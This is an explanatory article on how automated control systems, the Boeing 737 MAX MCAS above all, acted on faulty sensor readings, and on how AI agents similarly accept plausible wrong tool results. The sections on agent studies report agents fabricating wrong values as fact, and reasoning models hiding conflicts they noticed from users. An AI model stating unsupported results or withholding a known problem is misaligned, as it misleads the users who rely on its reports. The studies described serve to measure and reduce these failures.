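# Automated control systems that acted on faulty sensor readings, and what they teach about AI agents

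## How a control system or an AI agent comes to act on a wrong input

An automated control system measures some part of the world, computes a response and carries it out without waiting for a person. Autopilots, rocket guidance, planetary landers and car engine controls all work this way. When a sensor gives a wrong but plausible reading, the computer can calculate correctly and the machine will still do the wrong thing. Such readings contributed to the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, in 2018 and 2019. Engineers have developed defences against these sensor errors over several decades.

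AI agents have a similar problem. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. A tool is an external program such as a database, a search service or a file system, and it can return a perfectly formatted result with the wrong content. The engineers' defences may not carry over to agents, because a language model is very different from a flight computer. Judging whether they do requires knowing how each kind of system works when nothing is wrong.

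### The control loop

Cruise control is a common teaching example of feedback. The driver sets a speed. A sensor measures the car's actual speed, a computer compares the measurement with the setting, and a motor opens or closes the throttle to reduce the difference. The car speeds up or slows down, and the sensor measures again. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois summarise feedback as measuring the behaviour, comparing it with the desired behaviour, and acting on the comparison. Engineers call the computer the controller, the throttle motor the actuator, and the car the controlled process.

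The *STPA Handbook*, Nancy Leveson and John Thomas's guide to a hazard analysis method, includes a part of the controller that simple diagrams leave out, the process model. This is the controller's stored picture of the thing it controls, and the controller bases its commands on it. Sensor feedback helps keep the process model up to date. If the stored state is "descending" while the aircraft is climbing, a control program with no bugs can issue a dangerous command. The process model can become wrong because a sensor fails or because feedback is missing or late.

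Feedback can pass a sensor's error on to the system it controls, because it corrects the difference between the setting and the sensor's reading. Suppose the driver sets 100 km/h and the speed sensor reads 10 km/h too low. The controller opens the throttle until the sensor reads 100, at which point the car is doing 110. The measured difference is now zero, so the loop settles there, and no quantity inside it shows that anything is wrong.

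### The agent loop

An agent runs a similar loop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the one inside Codex, the company's family of software agents. A harness, the ordinary code that runs the model's tool calls and passes back the results, sends the model a prompt containing the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user.

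A paper on defending agents against tampered tool descriptions, *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), puts the same loop into symbols. At step *t* the agent has a memory *m*ₜ, which summarises the conversation, its past actions and the results so far. From that memory and the descriptions of the available tools, the model generates an action *a*ₜ. If the action is a tool call, the environment runs it and returns an observation *y*ₜ₊₁, and the memory becomes

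*m*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*m*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *y*ₜ₊₁).

The observation can be an answer or an error message. The formula has no term for whether *y* is true, so a wrong value enters the memory like a correct one and affects every later action. The agent can also pass it to other tools. When tools returned plausible wrong values in the long tool-use tasks of *PlanBench-XL* (2026), agents reused them in 42.2% of follow-ups, but they never reused an explicit error message.

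*The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) describes a harness in terms of control engineering, as a set of sensors, actuators and control loops, and matches the sensors and actuators with the inputs and outputs of tool calls. The match is loose in one respect, because a single tool call often both measures and acts, while a speed sensor only measures and a throttle motor only acts. For example, a call that saves a file also returns a message that the file is saved, and that message may be the only evidence the model gets.

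Indicators that show whether a command was sent, not whether it worked, have misled people too. Surfing Complexity's *Your lying virtual eyes*, a blog post on software incidents, recounts how operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant misread an indicator light in 1979. The light was off, so they thought a relief valve was closed. The light was working as designed, but it showed only whether the valve's solenoid, the electromagnet that operates it, had power. The valve had stuck open, and the operators did not diagnose the problem for several hours.

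### Kinds of sensor fault

Engineers have no agreed list of sensor faults. *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications* (Balaban, Saxena and colleagues) notes the lack of a common naming scheme and proposes five basic categories. *Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Jombo, Zhang and Lu, 2024) lists nine. Six kinds are enough to understand most accidents. In the table, *X* is the true value, and the sensor's output usually also includes some random noise.

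| Fault | What the sensor sends | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | *X* + *b*, where *b* is constant | A temperature probe has come partly loose from a hot surface and reads too low |
| Drift | *X* + *d*(*t*), an offset that changes with time | A resistance thermometer in great heat wanders by several degrees a year |
| Stuck value | A constant *C*, whatever *X* does | A jammed float shows a half-full tank while the tank empties |
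| Spike | *X*, apart from a brief and very fast jump | An airspeed reading leaps for a fraction of a second and comes back |
| Saturation | The end of the scale, once *X* has passed it | A gauge that stops at 100 degrees shows 100 in an oven at 140 |
| Loss of signal | Zero | A lead wire works loose and the output drops to nothing |

Balaban and colleagues also describe scaling faults, which multiply the true value by some factor, and intermittent faults, which come and go. They consider intermittent faults the hardest to track down.

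A stuck value can lie inside the normal operating range, as *Tureis* (2026), a paper on sensors in smart homes, points out, so it can look as if little is happening. Even a total loss of signal can pass for a real reading where zero is a possible value, such as the speed of a parked car. *Tureis* therefore also sorts faults by their consequence. A fail-stop fault shuts the sensor down, while a non-fail-stop fault leaves it running and producing incorrect data.

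### Detected failures and valid erroneous data

Aviation has precise terms for this difference because aircraft readings carry a validity flag, which shows whether the receiving computer may use the value. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), set out the terms in its review of the 737 MAX. Vanes on opposite sides of the fuselage measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. An electronic unit reads each vane and sends the angle to the flight control computers, normally labelled "valid".

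If the wiring breaks or shorts, the unit detects the failure and stops labelling the data valid. But if a bird strike bends the vane, or a workshop calibrates the sensor wrongly during a repair, the circuit is still sound and the unit sends a wrong angle labelled "valid". The FAA calls this "valid erroneous" data. The label is good evidence that the wiring works, but very weak evidence that the angle is correct. A fault that produces a wrong value with no error signal is a silent fault.

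A single faulty unit can flag some of its bad data as invalid and send the rest as valid. On Qantas flight 72, in October 2008, one of the three units that supply flight data to an Airbus A330 began sending spikes on all its parameters. According to the Australian investigators' report, ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the unit flagged its inertial data, such as pitch attitude, as invalid and raised a fault message, but sent its air data, including airspeed and angle of attack, as valid. Many of the spikes arose when the unit's processor combined the value of one parameter with the label of another. A validity flag can only reflect faults that the designers wrote tests for, and this unit had tests for almost all the problems that could occur with it, but none for this one. The failure was also extremely rare, with three known cases in over 128 million hours of operation, so it is hard to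 call the omission careless.

### The same split in tool results

Tools for AI agents can have something like a validity flag. In the Model Context Protocol, a standard through which outside programs offer tools to language models, a tool's result can include a field named isError. The protocol's developer documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, tells programmers to set the field to true when the model should see that a tool has failed, so that the model can read the message and recover. A Model Context Protocol proposal says the field should cover failures of an API (the interface through which one program calls another), invalid inputs and breaches of business rules. In each case, the tool's code has to detect the problem before it can report it. In a sample weather report in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), isError is set to false, which means that the tool raised no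 error, though the temperature could still be wrong.

A timeout is the simplest detected failure for an agent, because the model reads a message saying that the tool did not answer in time. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) gives an example of a silent failure. An agent asks a catalogue how many samples meet two conditions, but the catalogue's documentation has the name of one filter slightly wrong. The API ignores the filter it does not recognise, counts the samples that meet the other condition, and returns that number with status 200, the web's code for success. The number is correct for that one condition, but it is not the count the agent asked for. Similarly, the light at Three Mile Island correctly showed the state of the solenoid, when the operators wanted to know the state of the valve.

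Other silent faults resemble those in the table of sensor faults. A cache that keeps returning an old value behaves like a stuck sensor. An API that silently cuts a list short at its own maximum behaves like a saturated sensor, and Dip and colleagues found this behavior in 6 of the 14 public research APIs they could test for it. When they also counted ignored filters and dropped values, 11 of 15 APIs responded to at least one plausible mistake with a silent fault.

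In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested how agents respond to explicit and quiet errors. The explicit errors were a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter, and each gave the model an error message. In the quiet condition, the call succeeded and the result kept its type and shape, but its content was wrong. For example, a number was off by 20 to 60 percent, or a list was missing an item. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% with a quiet one.

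Wrong values also differ in where they arise. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the tool collection ToolUniverse, traces results from the tool through its API and a wrapper (the code that presents the API to the agent) to the agent itself. It defines a silent failure as a case where the call appears successful, the information is incomplete, altered, ambiguous or otherwise insufficient for the task, and the agent or user gets no adequate notice of this. The definition therefore covers more than wrong numbers, since a good answer from the tool can become a silent failure if the wrapper drops half of it without notice.

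### What a defence has to settle

A control system cannot tell from a single reading whether the sensor is working. A bent vane can produce the same very high angle-of-attack reading as an aircraft that is about to stall. Jombo and colleagues call telling sensor faults from real machine faults the most significant challenge in their field. Every defence therefore compares the reading with something the designer has to choose: a second sensor, a value calculated from other measurements, a fixed limit, or some relation that correct values must obey.

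Comparing readings helps only to the extent that their sources fail independently. Two vanes are little help in an ice storm that freezes both. An agent's easiest way to get a second reading is to call the same tool again, but this could not help in the main tests by Dip and colleagues, which were designed so that the fault repeated and the tool returned the same wrong number on every call.

If the comparison shows that two readings disagree, at least one must be wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. After rejecting an input, the system needs a fallback, which can be to continue in a reduced mode, stop, or hand over to a person. Each option has drawbacks, which the designer has to consider when setting the threshold for disagreement. A threshold that is too tight will keep switching the system off over harmless differences between healthy sensors, while one that is too loose will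 let real faults through.

Some faults will get through anyway. How much harm one wrong value can do depends on the system's authority, which is how much it may do based on its inputs without further confirmation. An agent that can only draft a refund has less authority than one that can pay it, even if both read the same faulty database. The redesigned 737 MAX illustrates all four choices. Its software compares the two vanes, accepts a difference of up to 5.5 degrees, switches the affected function off for the rest of the flight if a larger difference persists, and limits how far that function can push the nose down.

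The table below matches the parts of the two loops. This matching is a hypothesis to be tested. For each match, the right-hand column gives a condition that would have to hold for it to be useful in practice.

| Control system | AI agent | The match is useful if |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Tool that returns information | Tools go wrong in regular ways, as sensors do |
| Validity flag | Success status or error marker | The absence of an error is as weak a guarantee for tools as for sensors |
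| Controller and its process model | Language model and the results gathered in its prompt | An instruction to a model works as reliably as a rule in code |
| Actuator | Tool that changes files, records or accounts | Designers can limit what a single call may do |
| Redundant sensor | Second tool, source or model | The two do not go wrong together |
| Fallback | Trying another tool, answering "cannot be determined", asking a person | The agent can stop or hand over without doing damage |

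## How often agents accept a plausible wrong tool result

A flight computer can reject an angle labelled "valid" only if its designers wrote a check for it. A language model has general knowledge and can do arithmetic, so it might detect a wrong result even if nobody wrote a rule for it. If agents did this reliably, they would have little need for the engineers' defences.

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether models accept wrong tool results. They gave five models, including GPT-4, short arithmetic problems with a calculator's answer in which they had changed a digit, the order of magnitude or the sign. If the correct answer was 25, the model might see 21, 205 or −25. The models tended to copy the wrong answer, and some did far worse than they had without a calculator. A short warning that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to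 81% when the model reasoned step by step.

Those models are old, and they never called a tool, because the prompt already contained the calculator's answer. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 newer models that called tools themselves. The researchers measured how often wrong content from a tool reached the agent's final answer (the adoption rate), and how often this happened on questions the model had answered correctly without the tool (the override rate).

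| Tool | What the experimenters changed | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | A similar but wrong answer, such as a former chancellor for the current one | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second language model that summarises documents | A false claim in place of a main claim | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Program that runs the agent's code | Numbers off by a factor of up to two, half of them also with the wrong sign | 35.5% | 33.5% |

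It is sometimes reasonable for agents to accept a wrong web search result, because people give them search tools so that they will prefer fresh information to their own memory. That reason doesn't apply to arithmetic. The models solved 85.3% of the problems on their own, but still abandoned a third of their correct answers when the tool returned a different one.

Six models adopted a wrong number in 40.2% of cases when a tool call returned it, but in only 1.8% when the user supplied the same number in the prompt. The two conditions differed in other ways too, and there was almost no such gap with web search. Still, a model that rejects a wrong number in its prompt may accept the same number when it works as an agent.

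### Noticing a fault in the middle of a task

Kraishan tested six models on 24 longer tasks in simulated file systems, trading accounts and travel-booking services, for a total of 1,920 trials. In each trial with a fault, one tool call went wrong and later calls worked normally. A separate model read the call, the result and what the agent wrote next, without knowing whether there had been a fault, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

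The judge found that agents treated the result as a problem in 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value and 91.3% of trials with an explicit error. It found the same in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded and there was no fault. The 58.8% therefore probably overstates how often agents catch silent faults, because it includes some complaints they would have made even if the value had been correct. Compared with the fault-free trials, a wrong value raised the rate by 32 points and an explicit error raised it by 64.5.

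Detection rates for the three explicit errors were within a percentage point of each other, even though agents should retry after a timeout but make a new plan when a tool is missing. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message and not to the content of the result, which fits the data well. Timing doesn't explain the gap in detection between explicit errors and wrong values, because timeouts and wrong values occurred at the same median step.

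One weakness of the measure is that it counts an agent as having missed a fault if the agent noticed it but wrote nothing about it. The wrong values did little damage to the simulated environments. After a wrong value, 60.4% of trials ended in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model, while two fault-free runs ended in the same state as each other 63.3% of the time. But that comparison covers only things like files and bookings, and an agent can leave those in order while telling the user something false.

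### The same fault at the same point

Agents choose their own route through a task, so they encounter a planted fault at different points or never. In Kraishan's experiment, the fault never occurred in 226 trials. This variation makes it hard to compare models, or to separate the fault's effect from the effect of everything that came before it.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, used recordings of real e-commerce workflows. They cut each recording at a chosen point and gave every agent the part before the cut as its own history. The last result in that history came in three versions: the correct value, a plausible wrong value, or an explicit failure. The agent was then free to choose its next steps. In one example of a plausible wrong value, a user mainly watches local football, and one of the videos mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. The profile tool should return "local sports"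 as the user's interest, but returns "blockchain".

The benchmark has 167 such points from nine workflows. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, completed 72–83% of the tasks after a correct value, 51–56% after an explicit failure, and 28–40% after a silent fault. Both kinds of fault deprive the agent of the correct value, so the difference between them, about 21 percentage points on average, is a good estimate of how much the lack of a warning reduces task completion. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also reports the sharpest drops in performance when tools failed without an error message.

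Agents noticed the silent fault in only 21–34% of cases. This is lower than Kraishan's figure partly because the test was stricter, requiring agents to both identify the anomaly and act on it. Agents noticed 34% of numbers that had moved into a neighbouring range, but only 10% of categories that were too broad or too narrow.

Zhang and colleagues made recovery possible by having the affected tool return the correct value if the agent called it again. Agents that noticed the fault completed 65.5% of their tasks when they called the tool again and 38.7% when they did not. One agent retrieved the right timestamps on its second try and used them in its next call, but still failed because it then redefined the time window it was supposed to search and picked the wrong comment.

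### From a wrong result to a wrong answer

An agent that can't complete a task does much less harm by saying so than by confidently giving a wrong answer. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured how often each happens. They ran four agents on 30 tasks with real files and databases, introduced nine kinds of fault, and compared each final answer with the truth. Across 2,100 runs with faults, the share of correct answers ranged from 19% for Llama-3.1-8B to 68% for DeepSeek-V4. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of these runs ended in what they call fabrication, where the agent asserts a wrong or unsupported value as fact.

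Most of the nine faults produced an error message, so these totals understate how often silent faults lead to fabrication. When a tool returned only part of the data with no sign that anything was missing, 38.3% of runs ended in fabrication. The true rate is probably higher, because in many of these runs the fault had nothing to cut and left the data unchanged. When the operating system refused access to a file, 15.3% of runs ended in fabrication and 78.1% in an honest failure.

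"Fabrication" is a slightly misleading word for some of these cases. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it received only half of the rows in the file, which it added up correctly. Its error is very similar to that of a flight computer that calculates correctly from a bent vane's readings.

Kaynar and colleagues found that agents made things up less often when they kept retrying a visibly failing call. Agents that retried at least three times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for agents that retried once or not at all. When the tool returned partial or garbled data, agents nearly always accepted it with little or no retrying, repeating the call at most once in 91% of runs. The researchers call this silent ingestion.

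Agents might still have fabricated more because the tasks or tools differed between faults, so Kaynar and colleagues ran another test that varied only the content of the faulty result. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they received misleading partial data, and in 16.0% when they received a message that the data was unavailable. This is strong evidence that the plausible content itself causes much of the fabrication.

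### Telling agents to be careful

The warning that worked well for Sun and colleagues has helped agents less in the middle of a task. Kraishan told two Claude models to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what they expected. The models' detection of wrong values barely changed, going from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to state a value they had not obtained from a tool. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but not when the data was incomplete. An agent that hasn't detected the missing rows has no reason to apply the instruction.

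Other instructions helped somewhat. When Yang and colleagues told agents to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, the rate at which agents accepted wrong numbers from the code tool fell from 40.2% to 30.4%, and the rate for wrong search results fell from 75.4% to 70.0%. Zhang and colleagues added a separate step in which the agent considered whether to trust each result. All three models they tested noticed more faults but completed few extra tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed no extra tasks. These instructions were far less dependable than a check in a flight computer's code, which runs every time.

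### Whether stronger models trust tools more

Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, report that stronger models defer to their tools more. Their agents sorted scientific papers by subject with help from a graph neural network, a program that classifies each paper using its links to others. The network made ordinary errors, and the experimenters hadn't tampered with it. In the Qwen2.5 family, the agent's answer matched the network's 60% of the time for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 97% for the 3-billion model and 98% for the 7-billion model. The largest model could also request a score that indicated when the network was likely to be wrong, but in 83% of cases it read the label and made no further calls.

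The result is sound but narrow. Nearly all of the increase occurs between the two smallest models, and all three are tiny by current standards. Two other models with 7 billion parameters, from the Mistral and OLMo families, agreed with the network only 53% and 60% of the time. The smallest Qwen model's disagreements did not reflect good judgement, since its answers were less accurate than the network's.

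Broader tests mostly contradict the claim that stronger models trust tools more. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopt fewer wrong results, though not with every tool. In web search, for example, the adoption rate fell from 78.9% for Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters to 66.0% for the version with 31 billion. In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, the larger Llama model fabricated less than the smaller one.

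The evidence on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, is harder to reconcile. Kraishan found that they noticed faults 9.3 points less often than ordinary models. But Yang and colleagues found that reasoning reduced adoption of plausible wrong results in both Qwen3 sizes tested, and Kaynar and colleagues found that removing step-by-step reasoning raised fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6%. Part of the explanation may be that Kraishan counted what agents wrote after the faulty result, while the other two experiments scored final answers. An agent's answer can also omit a problem that its reasoning mentions. When two Qwen3 reasoning models adopted a wrong number from the code tool, they almost never warned the user, even though their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88–96% of cases and usually included the correct value.

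### Evidence that agents can resist or recover

Agents do much better in some settings. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* describes an experiment with HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The experimenters took successful runs, replaced one important tool result, and let the agent continue with working tools. Across 3,175 such runs, agents still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of those judged, mostly without mentioning the problem. The agents tested by Zhang and colleagues did far worse, although they also had working tools after the fault. The most likely reason is that a model can find a public fact in another article or in its own memory, but can find out what a particular customer watches only through the company's own tools. Starting from successful runs also favors questions that the models find easy.

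Models can also trust a tool too little. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined more than 32,000 cases of models using a tool to solve mathematics problems. In 40% to 60% of the wrong solutions, the model's reasoning conflicted with the tool's output, and in over half of these conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. Teaching agents to distrust tools in general would therefore probably prevent some errors but cause others.

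Still, even the best models often accept a wrong result when it is plausible and they have no easy way to check it. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted about half of the wrong search results that Yang and colleagues gave them. In Dip and colleagues' tests, repeating a call returned the same wrong number, and three frontier models with no added safeguard reported a wrong count in 59.0–89.4% of runs with a fault.

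## One sensor with too much authority: the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the 737 NG it replaced, mounted higher and farther forward. In a few unusual conditions, such as the approach to a stall, these engines make the control column feel lighter than US regulations allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). At a high angle of attack, MCAS tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down, so the pilot has to pull harder. It operates only when the pilots are flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

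### How the original MCAS worked

The FAA and KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' account of the first crash, describe the original sequence:

1. One of the two flight control computers ran MCAS for the whole flight. It read the angle of attack from the vane on its own side and ignored the other vane.
2. The computer compared this angle with a threshold that varied with Mach number, the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound.
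3. If the angle exceeded the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second. The movement could reach 2.5 degrees at low speed, which took just over nine seconds, but only 0.65 degrees at high speed, where the stabiliser has more effect.
4. Once the angle had fallen well below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back and reset.
5. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. This also reset MCAS, and if the angle still read high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

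In normal use the angle soon falls, so the fifth step does little harm. But if a faulty vane always reads high, MCAS keeps reactivating, each time moving the stabiliser from wherever the pilots left it. Boeing assumed that pilots would trim all the way back each time. If each activation adds *d* degrees of nose-down movement and the pilots remove only *u*, the stabiliser has moved *n*(*d* − *u*) degrees nose-down after *n* cycles. Without correction, two full activations could move it to the end of its nose-down travel.

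On other 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupts nose-down trim. Boeing disabled this feature while MCAS was active, because MCAS has to work while the pilot is pulling back.

### Why Boeing thought one vane was enough

MCAS originally had a limit of 0.6 degrees. Boeing raised it to 2.5 in 2016, after flight tests showed that the aircraft needed more help at low speed, but kept the same hazard rating. Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A major failure could have a probability of up to 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 10 million for a hazardous one. The rating also meant Boeing did not have to do the detailed failure analyses that might have exposed MCAS's dependence on one vane.

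KNKT estimated that a vane fails about once in a million flight hours, based on one failure in the MAX fleet's roughly 500,000 flight hours with two vanes per aircraft. A single event is weak evidence, and the longer record of all 737s suggests a lower rate. In more than 240 million flight hours, there were 25 false or genuine stall warnings, mostly due to angle-of-attack failures. At either rate, one vane was reliable enough for a hazard classified as major. The more serious mistake was underestimating what a wrong reading would do.

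Boeing had tested unintended activations in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly. It did not simulate a faulty vane, so the test pilots did not also have to deal with a false stall warning and conflicting airspeeds and altitudes. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to trim out each movement. KNKT's report is inconsistent about how far the tests went. It states in its findings that no simulator test reached the 2.5-degree limit, but it also reproduces an assessment in which Boeing rated a low-speed test at maximum authority "minor".

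Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. MCAS can move the stabiliser only 0.81 degrees in that time. Boeing expected pilots to hold the nose up with the column and then trim away the remaining force. The manuals did not describe MCAS, because Boeing considered it a background function that crews would not normally encounter.

### Lion Air 610

The faulty angle-of-attack sensor had replaced one that failed in a much safer way. In the days before the crash, airspeed and altitude had repeatedly disappeared from the captain's display because the earlier left sensor had a break in one of its coils that opened at lower temperatures. The electronics detected the failure and displayed warning flags instead of numbers.

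On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar installed a second-hand sensor that a Florida workshop had repaired the year before. The workshop had most likely calibrated it wrongly, and it read about 21 degrees too high. Its circuit was sound, so the flags caused by the old sensor's failure disappeared, and nothing flagged the new sensor's error.

An installation test should have caught the error. Boeing and US investigators later fitted a sensor that they had deliberately misaligned by 33 degrees, and it failed the test. The Denpasar engineer reported a satisfactory result but recorded no readings, and the photographs supplied as evidence showed a different aircraft.

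The crew of the next flight, to Jakarta, recovered. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started just after take-off and continued for about 96 minutes. The captain compared the two pilots' displays, decided that his own was wrong and gave control to the first officer. He then checked both displays against the standby instruments, which confirmed that his was wrong. After several unexplained nose-down movements, he treated the problem as a runaway stabiliser and switched off the electric trim. When he turned it back on, the movements returned almost immediately, so he switched it off for the rest of the flight and the crew trimmed by hand.

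The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to diagnose the problem, and they had help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, who warned the captain that the aircraft was diving. After the crash, the FAA nevertheless concluded from this one recovery that an average crew with no prior knowledge could diagnose the failure and handle it with existing procedures.

The captain reported the disagreeing instruments but not the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches. Engineers in Jakarta cleaned an electrical connector and flushed part of the air-pressure system, and the aircraft left the next morning with the same vane.

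On Lion Air 610, the stick shaker started as the nose lifted. MCAS activated after the crew retracted the flaps. The captain pulled back within two seconds but did not use the trim switches until MCAS had run for ten seconds. The crew then extended the flaps again, which stopped MCAS, and later retracted them. Over the next five minutes the captain countered about 20 activations, mostly by trimming long enough to keep the aircraft under control.

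He then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed for shorter periods. The flight recorder's figures for the final minute show how the remaining error grew. One trim unit is one degree of stabiliser movement, and lower numbers mean more nose-down trim.

| Time (UTC) | Input | Trim afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | Automatic nose-down trim, 8 seconds | 3.4, from 5.4 |
| 23:31:08 | First officer trims nose-up, 1 second | 3.5 |
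| 23:31:15 | MCAS, 3 seconds, then first officer, 1 second | 2.9 |
| 23:31:19 | First officer, 4 seconds | 3.4 |
| 23:31:27 | MCAS, 8 seconds | 1.3 |
| 23:31:36 | First officer, 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| 23:31:43 | MCAS, 4 seconds | 0.3 |

By the end, the first officer was pulling with a force of about 100 pounds. The regulations allow a maximum of 75, even for short periods with both hands. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

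### The missing alert

Boeing had intended every MAX to display the message AOA DISAGREE if the readings from its two vanes differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. The delivered software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge. About 20% of airlines had bought the gauge, but Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in a 2020 update.

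The alert would probably have been most useful to the engineers in Jakarta, because it would have pointed them to the vanes. It might have helped the pilots less, since its checklist did not tell them to do anything. KNKT concluded that the missing alert made the fault harder for both groups to diagnose. But even a working alert would not have stopped MCAS, which moved the stabiliser without using the much better reading from the second vane.

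### Ethiopian 302

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Its angle-of-attack vanes agreed during the take-off roll, but soon afterwards the left one read 74.5 degrees and the right one 15.3. According to the preliminary findings that KNKT summarises, there were four automatic nose-down commands, three of which moved the stabiliser.

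The FAA had responded to the first crash by ordering airlines to adopt a revised runaway-stabiliser procedure, but four months of warnings had not made the pilots a dependable safeguard against MCAS. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric trim, as the procedure required, and then reported that the manual trim was not working. The checklists now advise pilots to slow down, because a lower airspeed makes the manual trim easier to use.

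Investigators disagree about what went wrong with the vane. Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau blamed a fault in the aircraft's electrical system. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, found that the vane had broken off after hitting a foreign object, most likely a bird. It says the bureau's final report left out the evidence it had provided for this. The readings jumped suddenly from normal to an extreme angle, which fits the NTSB's explanation well but doesn't by itself rule out an electrical fault.

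The NTSB also called the bureau's finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to all MAX operators four months before the crash. That is a fair point about the Ethiopian flight, but it does not excuse leaving MCAS out of the original manuals.

The dispute matters for deciding whether Boeing's manufacturing was also at fault, but much less for judging MCAS. On either account, one wrong sensor reading was enough to make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

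### The redesigned software

Each flight control computer now reads both vanes. If their readings stay more than 5.5 degrees apart, MCAS and the related speed-trim function switch off automatically and a warning light comes on. The FAA says Boeing chose that limit to allow for sensor tolerances and normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage.

When the vanes agree closely enough, the computer uses a middle-value rule. It takes the left reading *L*, the right reading *R* and its own previous output, and keeps the middle one:

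*m*ₖ = median(*L*ₖ, *R*ₖ, *m*ₖ₋₁), starting from *m*₀ = 0.

In the FAA's example, the inputs are 1, 2 and 4, so the computer discards 1 and 4 and uses 2. If the vanes read 1 and 4 and the previous output was 2, the output stays at 2. If the vanes read 2 and 4 and the previous output was 1, the output rises to 2, the lower of the two readings. In general, the output changes only when both readings are above it or both are below it, and it then moves to the nearer reading.

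The rule works well against a vane that oscillates slightly. If the right vane reads a steady 2 degrees while the left swings between −1 and 5, the output remains 2. The rule is less effective against a constant error too small to trip the 5.5-degree check. Suppose the left vane reads 5 degrees too high. As the true angle rises from 0 to 10, the output follows the correct vane to 10. But when the true angle falls to 3, the vanes read 8 and 3, and the output is 8. The faulty vane can therefore delay the MCAS reset, although it can't trigger MCAS early.

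A system that takes the median of three independent sensors could keep working if one were faulty. Here the third input is only the computer's last output, which can't show which vane is wrong, so the software switches MCAS off when the two vanes disagree badly.

At one point on Lion Air 610, the left vane read 18 degrees and the right one −3. The original MCAS used 18. The readings differed by 21 degrees, almost four times the new software's limit, so the new software would disable MCAS once the difference had lasted long enough. Even if these readings had reached the middle-value rule at its starting output of zero, it would have returned median(18, −3, 0) = 0. The Ethiopian readings differed by 59.2 degrees, so they would also have failed the difference check.

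The Lion Air pilots would still have faced the stick shaker and conflicting instruments. The stall-warning computer gets its angle reading from a second electrical pickup inside the same vane, and the workshop's likely error would have affected both pickups. But MCAS would not have been pushing the nose down while the pilots dealt with the other warnings.

### Limits that apply even when the reading is wrong

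Boeing also limited MCAS to one activation each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold. Using the trim switches pauses MCAS but no longer resets it. If the angle is still high and rising when the pilot releases the switches, MCAS can continue, but its total movement for that activation cannot exceed the amount allowed at the start, which is at most 2.5 degrees.

A separate limit covers repeated events. The computer stores the stabiliser's position at the first activation and compares it with the current position. If the difference becomes too large, the computer disables MCAS while the pilots can still hold the aircraft level with the column alone. The FAA doesn't expect this limit to be needed, because the other changes should prevent the problem.

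These limits matter especially because the new MCAS can still run on one vane. After a detected failure in one vane's circuit, the computer skips both the comparison and the middle-value rule, and MCAS continues with the other vane. Both crashes began with one vane, but when a failure has been detected, the computer can at least identify which vane to ignore.

The FAA's reason is that this keeps MCAS and the speed-trim function available after a single detected failure. The MAX needs MCAS to meet the handling rules, so switching it off also has a drawback. The FAA considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and says any resulting activation would be limited to a single command of up to 2.5 degrees.

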